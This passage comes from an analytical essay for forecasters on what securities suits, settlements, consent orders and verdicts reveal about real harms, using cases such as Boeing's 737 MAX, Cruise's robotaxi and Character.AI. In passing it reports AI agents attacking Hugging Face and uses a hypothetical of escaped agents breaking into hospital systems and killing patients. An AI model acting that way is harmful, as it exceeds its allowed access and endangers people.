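Shah held that Boeing's claim after the first crash that "the 737 MAX is safe" was too vague to matter to a reasonable investor, who knew that a plane had crashed. Of the statements in the suit, this one was closest to what a forecaster would want to know, but it is no longer part of the case, and no jury in it will decide whether the statement was true.

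Claims about more specific statements survived. Boeing had told pilots that existing procedures were enough to handle a faulty MCAS activation. The funds allege that Boeing's safety board had already concluded that pilots would not know how to respond, and that Muilenburg received daily briefings on its findings. To win at trial, the funds would have to show that Boeing's advice to pilots was misleading. That could produce a finding about how MCAS behaved and whether pilots could counter it. Such a finding is about as close as the case could come to establishing what caused the crashes.

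Even then, the only loss that the funds can connect to this advice came from a news report in October 2019, not from either crash. The New York Times published messages in which a Boeing pilot, Mark Forkner, wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS. Boeing's shares fell 6.8% that day. Shah accepted the report as the only event that had corrected the advice to pilots, and rejected eight others, including Boeing's announcement that it might halt production.

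The remaining 251 statements concerned a later accident, in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Shah dismissed every claim based on them. He agreed that some of the statements were misleading, including assurances in 2023 that problems with the fuselages had no safety implications, but the funds had not shown that the executives knew they were misleading. Someone who heard only about the dismissal might not realize that he had accepted part of the investors' argument.

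His ruling describes both crashes and the warnings that preceded them in detail. These details are allegations, though they are easy to mistake for findings. A footnote explains that they come from the funds' complaint.

Other investors sued in Virginia over the Alaska Airlines accident. On 20 July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class for now, because they had not explained how they would calculate their losses (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). In August a Delaware court dismissed a suit in which shareholders tried to hold Boeing's directors responsible for the safety problems behind the accident (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

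None of these suits has produced a finding about either accident. The public learned about MCAS mainly from crash investigators, Congress and journalists. The families' cases are more closely tied to the deaths. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But Boeing had accepted responsibility for that crash in 2021, so even this jury decided only how much Boeing should pay.

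### Cruise's robotaxi

The Cruise accident injured one person. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Over the next two months, California withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless cars, federal regulators announced an investigation, and Cruise recalled its entire fleet of 950 vehicles. *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow, says these events revealed the truth to the market.

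Investors sued on 8 December 2023, alleging that GM and Cruise had exaggerated how well the cars drove themselves and misled the public about the accident. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had misdirected investors "to cover up the truth" (Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims*, 2025).

The judge's rulings on Cruise's descriptions of its technology depended on fine differences in wording. She dismissed the claim that "fully driverless" was misleading, but allowed a claim about the chief executive's description of the cars as operating with "the human out of the loop" to continue. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, explains that a reasonable investor could take the second phrase to mean that the cars needed no human input. The defendants did not dispute that humans were involved in operating them.

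In February 2026 the court dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. The rest of the case continued, and by June the investors were asking to proceed as a class (Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*, 2023).

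The suit has added little to what the public knew about the accident, because regulators had acted before it began. Cruise made deals with prosecutors and regulators over how it had reported the accident, and the defendants argued that the deal with prosecutors had no bearing on the investors' case. If the investors win, they will probably have proved that executives concealed what the car did, but not why it kept moving. That would still give a forecaster reason to put less trust in the company's reports of a clean safety record, since a company that hid one accident may have hidden others.

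### AI washing

Many investor suits about AI concern AI washing rather than an accident. A company exaggerates or invents its AI capabilities, and investors sue when the truth lowers the share price. Insurance Journal (2025) attributes the rise in AI-related suits in early 2025 to such accusations. In one case described by Alston & Bird, a court credited allegations that a company "relied on manual computations" and needed 100 IT employees to maintain its system.

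A victory for investors in a case like that would suggest that the product was less capable than advertised, and perhaps less dangerous. The headline could still be "Court finds company deceived public about its AI". A forecasting question with similar wording would resolve yes because the company had less AI than it claimed.

More of these cases are likely. The SEC's examiners made companies' statements about their AI capabilities a priority for 2026, according to Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026).

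An AI developer could also be accused of the opposite, understating what its models might do. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had warned investors that its agents "could" enter other companies' systems, when it knew they had already done so in tests. Whether that warning is misleading depends on the context. In May 2026 an appeals court rejected a claim that the clothing retailer Gap should have disclosed that a risk it warned about had already materialised, partly because all clothing retailers faced that risk. An escaped agent is a more distinct event, so the developer would be in a weaker position than Gap. A judgment against the developer could establish that earlier break-ins had occurred and that executives knew of them, so a forecaster could learn more from it than from most securities cases.

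### Why lost share value does not count as damage

The sums in these cases easily exceed the $1 billion threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But under section 22757.16, lost equity value is not property damage, so a $40 billion fall in the developer's market value after the attack would not count towards the threshold.

Without that exclusion, companies would meet the threshold all the time. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a half-yearly count by a consulting firm, measures how much market value each sued company lost at the end of the period its investors complain about. The median loss in the first half of 2026 was $581 million. Nine suits followed falls of at least $5 billion, and three of those suits were related to AI. Cornerstone warns that its measure indicates neither liability nor damages, because share prices also respond to unrelated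 news.

There are good reasons to leave shareholders' losses out of a count of harm. If a company's shares were overpriced, investors who sold before the truth emerged gained at the expense of those who bought. Part of the fall in share price may also reflect compensation the company is expected to pay its victims, and adding that to the victims' own losses would count the same harm twice. A question that refers only to "$1 billion in damage" doesn't specify whether shareholders' losses count, so someone may well argue that an investor settlement above that amount resolves it yes.

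### The filing as an early signal

Investors filed 207 securities class actions in 2025, down from 226 the year before, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026). Filings sped up in the first half of 2026, when the consulting firm Cornerstone counted 121 in federal and state courts and NERA, another consulting firm, counted 118 in federal courts alone. At NERA's rate, the year would beat the record of 233 set in 2023 (Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge*, 2026).

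The number related to AI has grown faster:

| Period | AI-related filings counted by Cornerstone |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 |

Of the 15 suits in the first half of 2026, seven were about developing AI and most of the others were about data centres or hardware. None concerned self-driving cars. For the first time since 2016, Cornerstone found no new suits in its cybersecurity category, which covers data breaches and security flaws.

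After a disaster at a listed company, investors are likely to sue quickly, and anyone can find the filing. But a suit is only weak evidence of a disaster, because investors sue over many other things. Cornerstone estimates that 4.4% of companies on the main US exchanges will face a securities class action in 2026. Suppose that a listed AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that a disaster would have a 90% chance of leading to an investor suit. If the developer's risk of being sued without a disaster were the average company's 4.4%, news of a suit would raise the probability of a disaster from 1% to about 17%. AI developers probably face more suits than the average company, so the true figure would be lower.

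A forecaster who reads the complaint can judge whether AI caused serious harm much better than one who knows only that a suit was filed, since investors suing over a deadly attack would mention it on the first pages. But by then the forecaster would almost certainly have read about the attack in the news. A filing is most informative when lawyers have found former employees who describe an incident the company never disclosed.

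### The outcome as evidence of harm

Few of these cases reach a decision on the facts. In recent years NERA has counted more dismissals than settlements. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* reports 74 settlements in 2025, worth $3.0 billion in total, with a median of $17.3 million. The median time from filing to the settlement hearing was 3.5 years.

Most companies settle long before a judge weighs any evidence. Between 2016 and 2025, investors settled 728 cases that included claims under Rule 10b-5. About a quarter of them (177) settled before the judge ruled on a motion to dismiss, and only 32 (about 4%) settled after a ruling on summary judgment.

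The amount of a settlement is weak evidence of how many people were hurt. Cornerstone finds that the best predictor of the amount is an estimate of the investors' losses. Other factors include the company's size, whether it faced criminal charges and whether a large institution led the case. Cornerstone doesn't list the number of injured people as a factor. A developer might pay investors $500 million over an attack that killed nobody and $10 million over one that killed 60 people, if the first attack lowered its share price more.

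Securities lawsuits rarely go to trial. None did in 2025, but three did in the first half of 2026, making it the first year since 2009 with more than one trial. In March a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter. In April another jury cleared two executives and an investment firm accused of using false press releases to inflate the share price of Vaxart, which was researching a vaccine. In May a third jury cleared Exxon of misleading investors about the profitability of some of its operations, in a case that began in 2016.

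What a verdict proves depends on the statement in dispute. If a jury found that the hospital developer had lied about its approval step, a forecaster would know that the safeguard was defective and that executives knew it, but not that anyone had died. The verdict would be direct evidence of harm only if the developer had falsely denied harm, such as by telling investors that no patient had died because of its agents.

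## Why settlements often leave the facts undecided

A settlement is a contract in which a plaintiff gives up a claim, usually in return for money or a promise to change something. The two sides can settle a case over 60 deaths without anyone deciding what caused them. Some of the first prominent lawsuits over suicides linked to AI chatbots ended this way in January 2026.

### Why both sides settle

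Suppose one of the families in the hospital case has a 50% chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost the family $1 million and the developer $2 million. If they went to trial, the family would gain $4 million on average and the developer would lose $7 million, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both. Settling also protects the family from waiting years and getting nothing, and it spares the developer the risk of punitive damages and public testimony by its executives.

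Cases with clear evidence are easier to settle. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that cases reach trial mainly when the two sides disagree about who will win. If the developer's logs plainly show that its agents shut down a hospital's systems and that a patient died as a result, both sides will expect the family to win and will only have to agree on an amount. The cases that reach a verdict will tend to be those with mixed evidence, so a forecaster who waits for a court to confirm harm may never get a ruling on the clearest cases.

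Public authorities have similar motives for settling. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the agency settles when an immediate result serves the public better than going to trial, with its cost and risk. Settling can also return money to injured investors sooner. The SEC acknowledges that by settling it gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact.

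### What a settlement leaves on the record

In a no-admission settlement, the defendant admits neither wrongdoing nor the alleged facts. In the contract, the company often denies liability and says it is paying to avoid the expense of a trial.

Private parties can also agree to keep the terms secret, and the plaintiff's lawyers may have to return or destroy the documents they obtained in discovery. Brooke Melton's parents, for example, sued General Motors over its ignition switch after she died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Their lawyer and his expert discovered that somebody had changed the switch's design without changing its part number, which made the defect hard to trace. GM settled on confidential terms in September 2013, five months before it began recalling the cars. Some states limit such secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes a contract unenforceable to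 the extent that it conceals a public hazard, but somebody has to go to court to invoke it.

When a public authority settles, the terms are usually public, and a judge often signs them as a consent judgment. The judge has heard no witnesses, and many consent judgments state that there was no trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law. A consent judgment is still easy to mistake for a victory at trial, because it is a court order and may include a large penalty.

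Courts in later cases also limit the use of settlements as evidence. Under Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party cannot use a settlement, or statements made while negotiating one, to prove that a disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth. If the developer paid one hospital family $8 million, the next family's lawyer could not tell jurors about the payment to show that the agents had killed patients. The lawyer could mention it for another purpose, such as showing that a witness who had taken the developer's money might be biased.

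Under a rule called issue preclusion, a court's finding of fact in one case can bind the parties in a later one. The parties must actually have litigated the fact, the court must have decided it in a valid final judgment, and the judgment must have depended on it. In Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979), the SEC had already proved at trial that a company had sent its shareholders a misleading document. The Supreme Court held that shareholders suing the same company could rely on that finding. A developer facing claims from 60 families therefore has good reason to settle before a court decides anything, because findings against it in one case could be used in the others.

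A settlement does not ordinarily decide the underlying issues, even when a court enters it as a consent judgment, unless the parties clearly intend it to. The Supreme Court applied this rule in Arizona v. California (2000), where the Quechan Tribe claimed water rights for land near the Colorado River. In 1983 the tribe had accepted $15 million from the federal government to settle an earlier case about the same land, and the states argued that this prevented it from claiming that it still owned the land. But in the earlier case the tribe had argued both that the government had taken the land and owed compensation, and, alternatively, that the land still belonged to the tribe and the government was trespassing. The $15 million was consistent with either theory, and the Court held that the settlement had not decided who owned the land.

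### The SEC's no-deny policy

For more than 50 years, under a policy it adopted in 1972, the SEC would not settle a case involving a sanction unless the defendant agreed not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC did not want to give the impression that it had punished someone for conduct that "did not, in fact, occur". But it seldom demanded an admission, so defendants typically settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The promise did not cover testimony or arguments in other lawsuits, so a company could settle with the SEC and then dispute the same facts in court against its own investors.

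This practice led to a long dispute over Citigroup. In 2011 the SEC accused the bank of misleading investors about a fund linked to risky mortgages, and Citigroup agreed to pay about $285 million without admitting anything. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal, which he called "worse than mindless", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn (2014), quotes him as wanting "cold, hard, solid facts, established either by admissions or by trials". He wrote that without such facts, a court's power to issue injunctions is "simply an engine of oppression".

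An appeals court overruled Judge Rakoff in 2014. "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism", the judges wrote, as quoted by The D&O Diary (2014), a blog about the liability of company directors. A judge may check that a settlement with the SEC is fair and reasonable and does not harm the public interest, but may not insist that the SEC first prove its allegations. *Of Truth, Pragmatism, and Sour Grapes* (Edwards, 2016) recounts that Rakoff then approved the settlement, complaining that he had been left "with nothing but sour grapes".

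Part of the Citigroup dispute did reach a jury, because the SEC had also sued Brian Stoker, a manager who had worked on the fund. In 2012 jurors in Rakoff's court cleared him. His lawyer had argued that he was taking the blame for his superiors, so the verdict does not show whether the bank lied to investors. The bank's payment does not settle that question either.

The SEC rescinded the no-deny policy in May 2026 and said it would not enforce it against anyone who had already settled. It also said it was not aware of ever having tried to reopen a case because a defendant had broken a no-deny promise. It can still negotiate for an admission. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a challenge to the old policy, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*.

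Forecasters will now hear more denials. Neily (2026), in *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*, writes that many former defendants are eager to tell their stories. The denials will be weak evidence, because guilty companies can issue them as easily as innocent companies can. A company's silence was uninformative under the old policy because it had promised not to deny the allegations. Silence may now be slightly more informative, though lawyers often advise clients to keep quiet while other suits are pending.

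### Character.AI and Pieces Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and a Florida judge allowed her product-liability claim to proceed. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. CNN's Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

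The companies had agreed to a "settlement in principle" but did not disclose the details, and they did not admit liability in those filings, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or, for good cause, reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). A forecaster who checked only how the case ended would see a dismissal, which would also have been the result if the judge had found no legal basis for the claim. No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

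K.G.M.'s lawsuit over social media allows a rare comparison between settling and going to trial. She accused four companies of designing their platforms to addict young users. Snap reached a confidential settlement with her on 20 January 2026, and TikTok agreed to settle a week later, hours before jury selection was due to begin (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026)). Meta and Google went to trial, and the jury found against them. It never considered whether Snap or TikTok had harmed her, so its verdict does not show that Instagram harmed her and TikTok did not.

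In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI software to summarise hospital patients' records. An error in such software could injure a patient, and Pieces had advertised a very low rate of "hallucinations", meaning statements that the AI makes up. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the settlement resolved allegations that Pieces had deployed its products at several Texas hospitals after making false and misleading statements.

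The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that the attorney general can accept from a company. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, such a promise "shall not be considered an admission of prior violation". A court has to approve it but does not have to try the allegations. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The company therefore did not concede that its advertising was false or that its software had hurt a patient.

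If Pieces breaks a promise it made in the agreement, Texas law treats the breach as prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it. A court in a later case could then penalise Pieces without deciding whether its original claims were true.

### Deals that do establish facts

A guilty plea is the clearest exception. A federal judge must determine that a plea has a factual basis before entering judgment on it, and the conviction can bind the defendant in later civil suits. In June 2020, the California power company PG&E pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire that its equipment had started near the town of Paradise. The plea came only 19 months after the fire. A similar plea by an AI developer would confirm, without a trial, that a single incident had caused more than 50 deaths.

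Prosecutors can also offer a company a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company meets conditions over a set period, often three years. These agreements usually include a statement of facts. In one example from the U.S. Department of Justice, the company accepts that the facts are "true and accurate" and promises not to dispute them if the prosecution goes ahead. These facts are concessions rather than court findings, but they can be better evidence than a verdict, because the company knows what happened and is admitting something against its own interest.

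A company may also concede more than a jury would accept, because a conviction could ruin it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about MCAS, the automated system involved in both 737 MAX crashes. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year. The acquittal does not show that Boeing's admission was false, because prosecutors had to prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

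Boeing's agreement also led, by an unusual route, to a finding about the deaths. Relatives of the passengers argued that the law on crime victims had entitled them to be consulted about the deal. To decide this, Judge Reed O'Connor had to determine whether Boeing's crime had caused the crashes. In October 2022, after hearing evidence, he concluded that 346 people would not have died but for the company's conspiracy to defraud its regulator. A forecaster waiting for a verdict or a penalty could easily have missed this finding.

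A company's admissions in a settlement depend on what prosecutors need and what its lawyers will accept. In 2015 General Motors admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to regulators and had misled consumers about it. The U.S. Department of Justice said when it announced the agreement that GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, although the company's compensation fund had accepted claims for 124.

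Civil settlements can also include admissions. The SEC began demanding them in some cases in 2013, while the Citigroup appeal was pending. That September, JPMorgan paid the agency $200 million over its handling of more than $6 billion in trading losses, admitted the underlying facts and acknowledged that it had broken the law.

### Cruise's deals over the 2023 accident

Cruise is the closest precedent for an AI company's failure to report an incident leading to official confirmation of the harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, required the company to report certain crashes within a day of learning of them and to update the report on the tenth day. Each report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

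On 3 October 2023, the day after its robotaxi hit the pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise filed a report that did not mention that the car had dragged her. Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day report and did not include it in a report until 3 November. But it had given NHTSA a video of the whole accident on 3 October, and according to NHTSA's announcement, the regulator noticed the omission after watching it.

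Cruise settled with NHTSA in September 2024 for $1.5 million. The *Consent Order* states as fact that the car, after stopping, "resumed movement, dragging the pedestrian for approximately 20 feet". But it says only that NHTSA "asserted" that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the reports and that the reports broke the rules, and it includes no admission by Cruise on either point. The order is therefore better evidence that the car hurt someone than that the company broke the law.

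Two months later, prosecutors obtained more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with a $500,000 fine. Cruise admitted and accepted responsibility for the charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Although the charge concerned the report rather than the injury, the agreement also explains part of what went wrong in the car. Its detection system did not detect the woman underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her along.

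Several circumstances made this easier. The dragging was on video and was public knowledge by the time of both deals, so Cruise lost little by conceding it. The company had hired an outside law firm to investigate and had published the results, which prosecutors counted in its favour. There was also only one victim, and nobody needed statistics to show that the dragging had hurt her.

The hospital case would be harder. The developer might hold the only complete logs, and it could dispute the cause of every death. If it had failed to report the attack under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek only a civil penalty under that law, and the parties might well agree on a consent judgment without admissions. Federal prosecutors could get involved if the developer had falsified records to obstruct a federal investigation, and they might then obtain a statement of facts like Cruise's.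 But that charge would not require an admission that 60 people had died. A company facing 60 wrongful-death suits would fight hard to keep that admission out of the statement, and prosecutors might drop it to reach a deal quickly.

### Whether a large payment is evidence of harm

If a company admits nothing, the amount it paid may be the only clue to what happened. A developer seems unlikely to pay $350 million over an attack that its agents did not carry out. The developer has also seen its own logs. If companies that know they caused deaths are more willing to pay than companies that know they did not, the payment is some evidence of what the developer knows.

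The drafters' notes to Rule 408 partly support this reasoning. They say that an offer to settle may reflect a desire for peace rather than a weak case, but that how convincing this is depends on the size of the offer relative to the claim. On a $10 million claim, a $50,000 payment looks like the price of avoiding a trial, while a $9 million payment is hard to explain unless the company expected to lose.

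The amount alone is much less informative, because companies also pay to avoid unlikely but ruinous outcomes. Suppose the families sue for $6 billion, and the developer thinks it has only a 5% chance of losing. Its expected loss is $300 million, so if a trial would cost another $50 million, it should be willing to pay up to $350 million to settle. A company that feared bankruptcy or was about to sell shares to the public might pay more. If the families had sued for only $400 million, a $350 million settlement would suggest that the developer thought it had at least a 75% chance of losing.

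A high chance that a developer will lose in court doesn't imply a high chance that its AI killed someone. The developer may have a poor case for other reasons, or the claim may not involve physical harm, as when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books.

A forecaster can still give the payment some weight. Suppose the forecaster initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the agents caused deaths, and that 60% of developers would pay more than $100 million if their agents had killed people, while 20% would pay that much to end the same accusations if their agents had not. News of such a payment should then raise the probability to about 56%, which is a substantial change but leaves the question open.

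Companies may also pay extra to avoid an admission, so the largest payments do not always produce the most informative documents. PG&E was fined about $3.5 million for the 84 deaths, a small fraction of what Citigroup paid without admitting anything. Cruise's largest known payment over its accident appears to be its settlement with the injured pedestrian, which press reports put at between $8 million and $12 million. That is several times what Cruise paid NHTSA and the prosecutors combined, but the settlement produced no public account of what the car had done.

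## How long a finding takes and what its absence means

A forecasting question about the hospital attack may reach its deadline without a court finding that AI agents killed anyone. This could mean that they killed nobody, but it could also mean that the case is still awaiting trial, the developer settled, or the families never sued. How much the missing finding should change a forecast depends on the lag between the harm and the legal outcome the question requires, and on what share of real harms ever lead to such an outcome.

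### From the harm to a final judgment

The lag between a harm and a final judgment has four stages: discovering the harm, filing a suit, reaching a first judgment, and then reaching a final one.

Courts have no statistics on how long harms take to discover, because their records begin when somebody files a case. The hospitals would notice within minutes that their computers had stopped, but investigators might need weeks to trace the attack to AI agents. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May 2026 but did not identify until 21 July that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own. Harm that looks like ordinary bad luck can stay hidden for much longer. Brooke Melton died in 2010, and General Motors started recalling cars with the faulty ignition switch in 2014. If a popular diagnostic model made doctors miss slightly more cancers, each case would look like an isolated mistake, and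 it might take a statistical study to reveal the pattern.

Victims who know the cause can sue within weeks or wait until just before the legal deadline. In California, the deadline for personal injury suits is generally two years. The legal nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI 11 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and California sued after four months. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI about eight months after her son's death. The Benavides family took about two years to sue Tesla.

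The wait for a trial is usually longer. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for federal civil cases in the year to June 2026. The median was 33.1 months in Massachusetts, 57.1 in the Brooklyn-based Eastern District of New York and 66.4 in the District of Columbia. The two fastest federal districts in 2025 were the Southern District of Florida, with a median of 16.4 months, and the Eastern District of Virginia, with 17.9, according to Tata's (2026) *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*.

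A district's speed is a poor guide to how long a complicated case will take there. The Benavides trial in the Southern District of Florida reached a verdict more than four years after the family sued. The medians also leave out pending cases. At the end of June 2026, 26.2% of pending federal civil cases were more than three years old.

The same statistics give a much shorter median of 6.9 months from filing to the end of a civil case. That figure covers cases that end in any way, including dismissals and early settlements, so it is a poor guide to how long a finding takes. It is also unstable, having been 22.5 months the year before, probably because courts had closed large batches of old claims.

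Most American injury suits are in state courts, where delays vary at least as much. Some other countries are quicker. In England and Wales, the median time to trial for larger county court claims was 54.3 weeks in the first quarter of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026). However, a suit over dozens of deaths would probably go to the High Court.

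After a verdict, the loser usually asks the trial judge to overturn it, which took six months in the Benavides case. The median federal civil appeal, excluding prisoners' petitions, took 11.5 months from the notice of appeal to the decision, according to U.S. Courts, and 13.8 months in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. The loser then has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court receives 7,000 to 8,000 such requests per term and hears arguments in about 80 cases, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, so for most litigants this step adds only a few months.

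Suppose an attack happens in January 2027, the families sue in July, and the case takes the median time to reach a federal trial. The verdict would come in about May 2030, and a decision on appeal in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. Both would come too late for a question with a deadline at the end of 2029.

### Delays in actual cases

The table gives dates for some of the cases discussed so far and for two more that ended in reversals. For gradual harms, the delay starts when the suit was filed.

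| Case | Harm | Suit or charge | First decision or admission | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi | October 2023 | 2024 | Admission, November 2024 | 13 months | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| PG&E, Paradise fire | November 2018 | 2020 | Guilty plea, June 2020 | 19 months | Conviction |
| Italy's data-protection authority and OpenAI | Data breach, March 2023 | January 2024 | Fine, November 2024 | 19 months | Court annulled the fine, March 2026 |
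| New Mexico v. Meta | Gradual | December 2023 | Verdict, March 2026 | 2 years 3 months from filing | Judge's nuisance ruling, August 2026; Meta plans to appeal |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and Google | Gradual | 2023 | Verdict, March 2026 | More than 2 years from filing | Judge upheld the verdict, June 2026; companies plan to appeal |
| Boeing 737 MAX, criminal case | October 2018 and March 2019 | January 2021 | Finding that 346 people would not otherwise have died, October 2022 | 4 years from the first crash | The finding came in a dispute over victims' rights |
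| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months | Judge refused a new trial, February 2026; appeal expected |
| Sony v. Cox | 2013–2014 | 2018 | Verdict, December 2019 | 5 to 7 years | Supreme Court reversed, March 2026 |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | None | – | Settlement, January 2026 |

In the two quickest American cases, the company admitted what had happened. When a company fought a suit over a specific accident, a finding took much longer. The families in the hospital case will probably wait closer to the six years of the Benavides case than the 19 months of the PG&E case, unless the developer pleads guilty to criminal charges.

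The sample is small and biased towards short delays. All but one of these cases have produced a decision. The slowest cases from the same years are still pending, so they have no date to enter in the column of first decisions. Boeing's investors, for instance, were still waiting for a trial more than seven years after the crashes.

### Reversals on appeal

A question that accepts a first judgment can resolve yes based on a decision that a higher court later overturns. U.S. Courts reports that federal appeals courts reversed 647 of the 5,602 private civil cases they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, or 11.5%, not counting prisoners' and bankruptcy cases. But many of those appeals challenged a dismissal or another ruling before trial, so the rate for appeals of trial judgments alone may differ.

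Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux*, studied only cases that had gone to trial, using 8,872 completed civil trials in state courts and the 646 concluded appeals that followed. Appeals courts reversed in 40.9% of defendants' appeals and 21% of plaintiffs' appeals, and reversed jury trials more often than trials by a judge alone (33.1% against 25%). If a jury holds an AI developer liable for deaths, the appeal will come from a defendant after a jury trial, so 40% is a more realistic starting point than 11.5%. But only a minority of the trials led to an appeal, and losing defendants presumably appealed when they thought they had a good argument.

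A reversal often reveals little about the harm itself. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without identifying a legal basis for using personal data and had told people too little about that use. It also concluded that OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages and had not notified the regulator of a data breach in March 2023, in which some users could see the titles of other people's conversations.

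OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds, and the judge decided the case on the first. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations already complete by then. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) held instead that the Garante should have transferred the pending case to Ireland, and it annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that there is still no ruling on whether OpenAI's training practices broke the law.

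The court did not publish its reasons until May, so for ten weeks outsiders knew that OpenAI had won but not why. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, asked whether the court had rejected the finding of violations or only the size of the fine. It turned out to be neither. The article also notes that the Garante might still appeal, and that the Garante's decision was the only final GDPR decision any European regulator had adopted about ChatGPT's launch. A few days earlier, a court in Luxembourg had annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon while largely upholding the violations, because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

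The plaintiffs in the Cox case suffered their setback at a later stage. More than 50 record labels sued Cox, an internet provider, in 2018, arguing that it had knowingly kept customers who repeatedly pirated music. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The case was tried in the Eastern District of Virginia, a fast court, and the verdict came less than a year and a half after the suit, which is about normal there.

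The appeals took more than six years. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that an appeals court threw out one of the two theories of liability and ordered a new decision on damages. The Supreme Court then rejected the other theory, holding that a provider is liable for its users' piracy only if it encouraged the piracy or offered a service tailored to it. Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026) reports that the justices ruled 9–0 on 25 March 2026, ending the lawsuit.

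Cox's customers had still pirated the music, so a forecaster who treated the final result as evidence about piracy would have been badly misled. The same could happen with AI. A jury might find that a developer's agents killed 60 patients, and an appeals court might rule years later that the developer owed those patients no legal duty. A question that required a final judgment against the developer would then resolve no, even though nobody had disproved the jury's finding about the deaths.

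### Harms that never produce a finding

Many people with a good claim never sue. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, a study of New York hospital records from the 1980s, identified 280 patients injured by negligent care. Only eight of them filed a malpractice claim, which gives a weighted statewide estimate of about 1.5% of such patients. There were far more claims in total than that percentage suggests, because most came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury.

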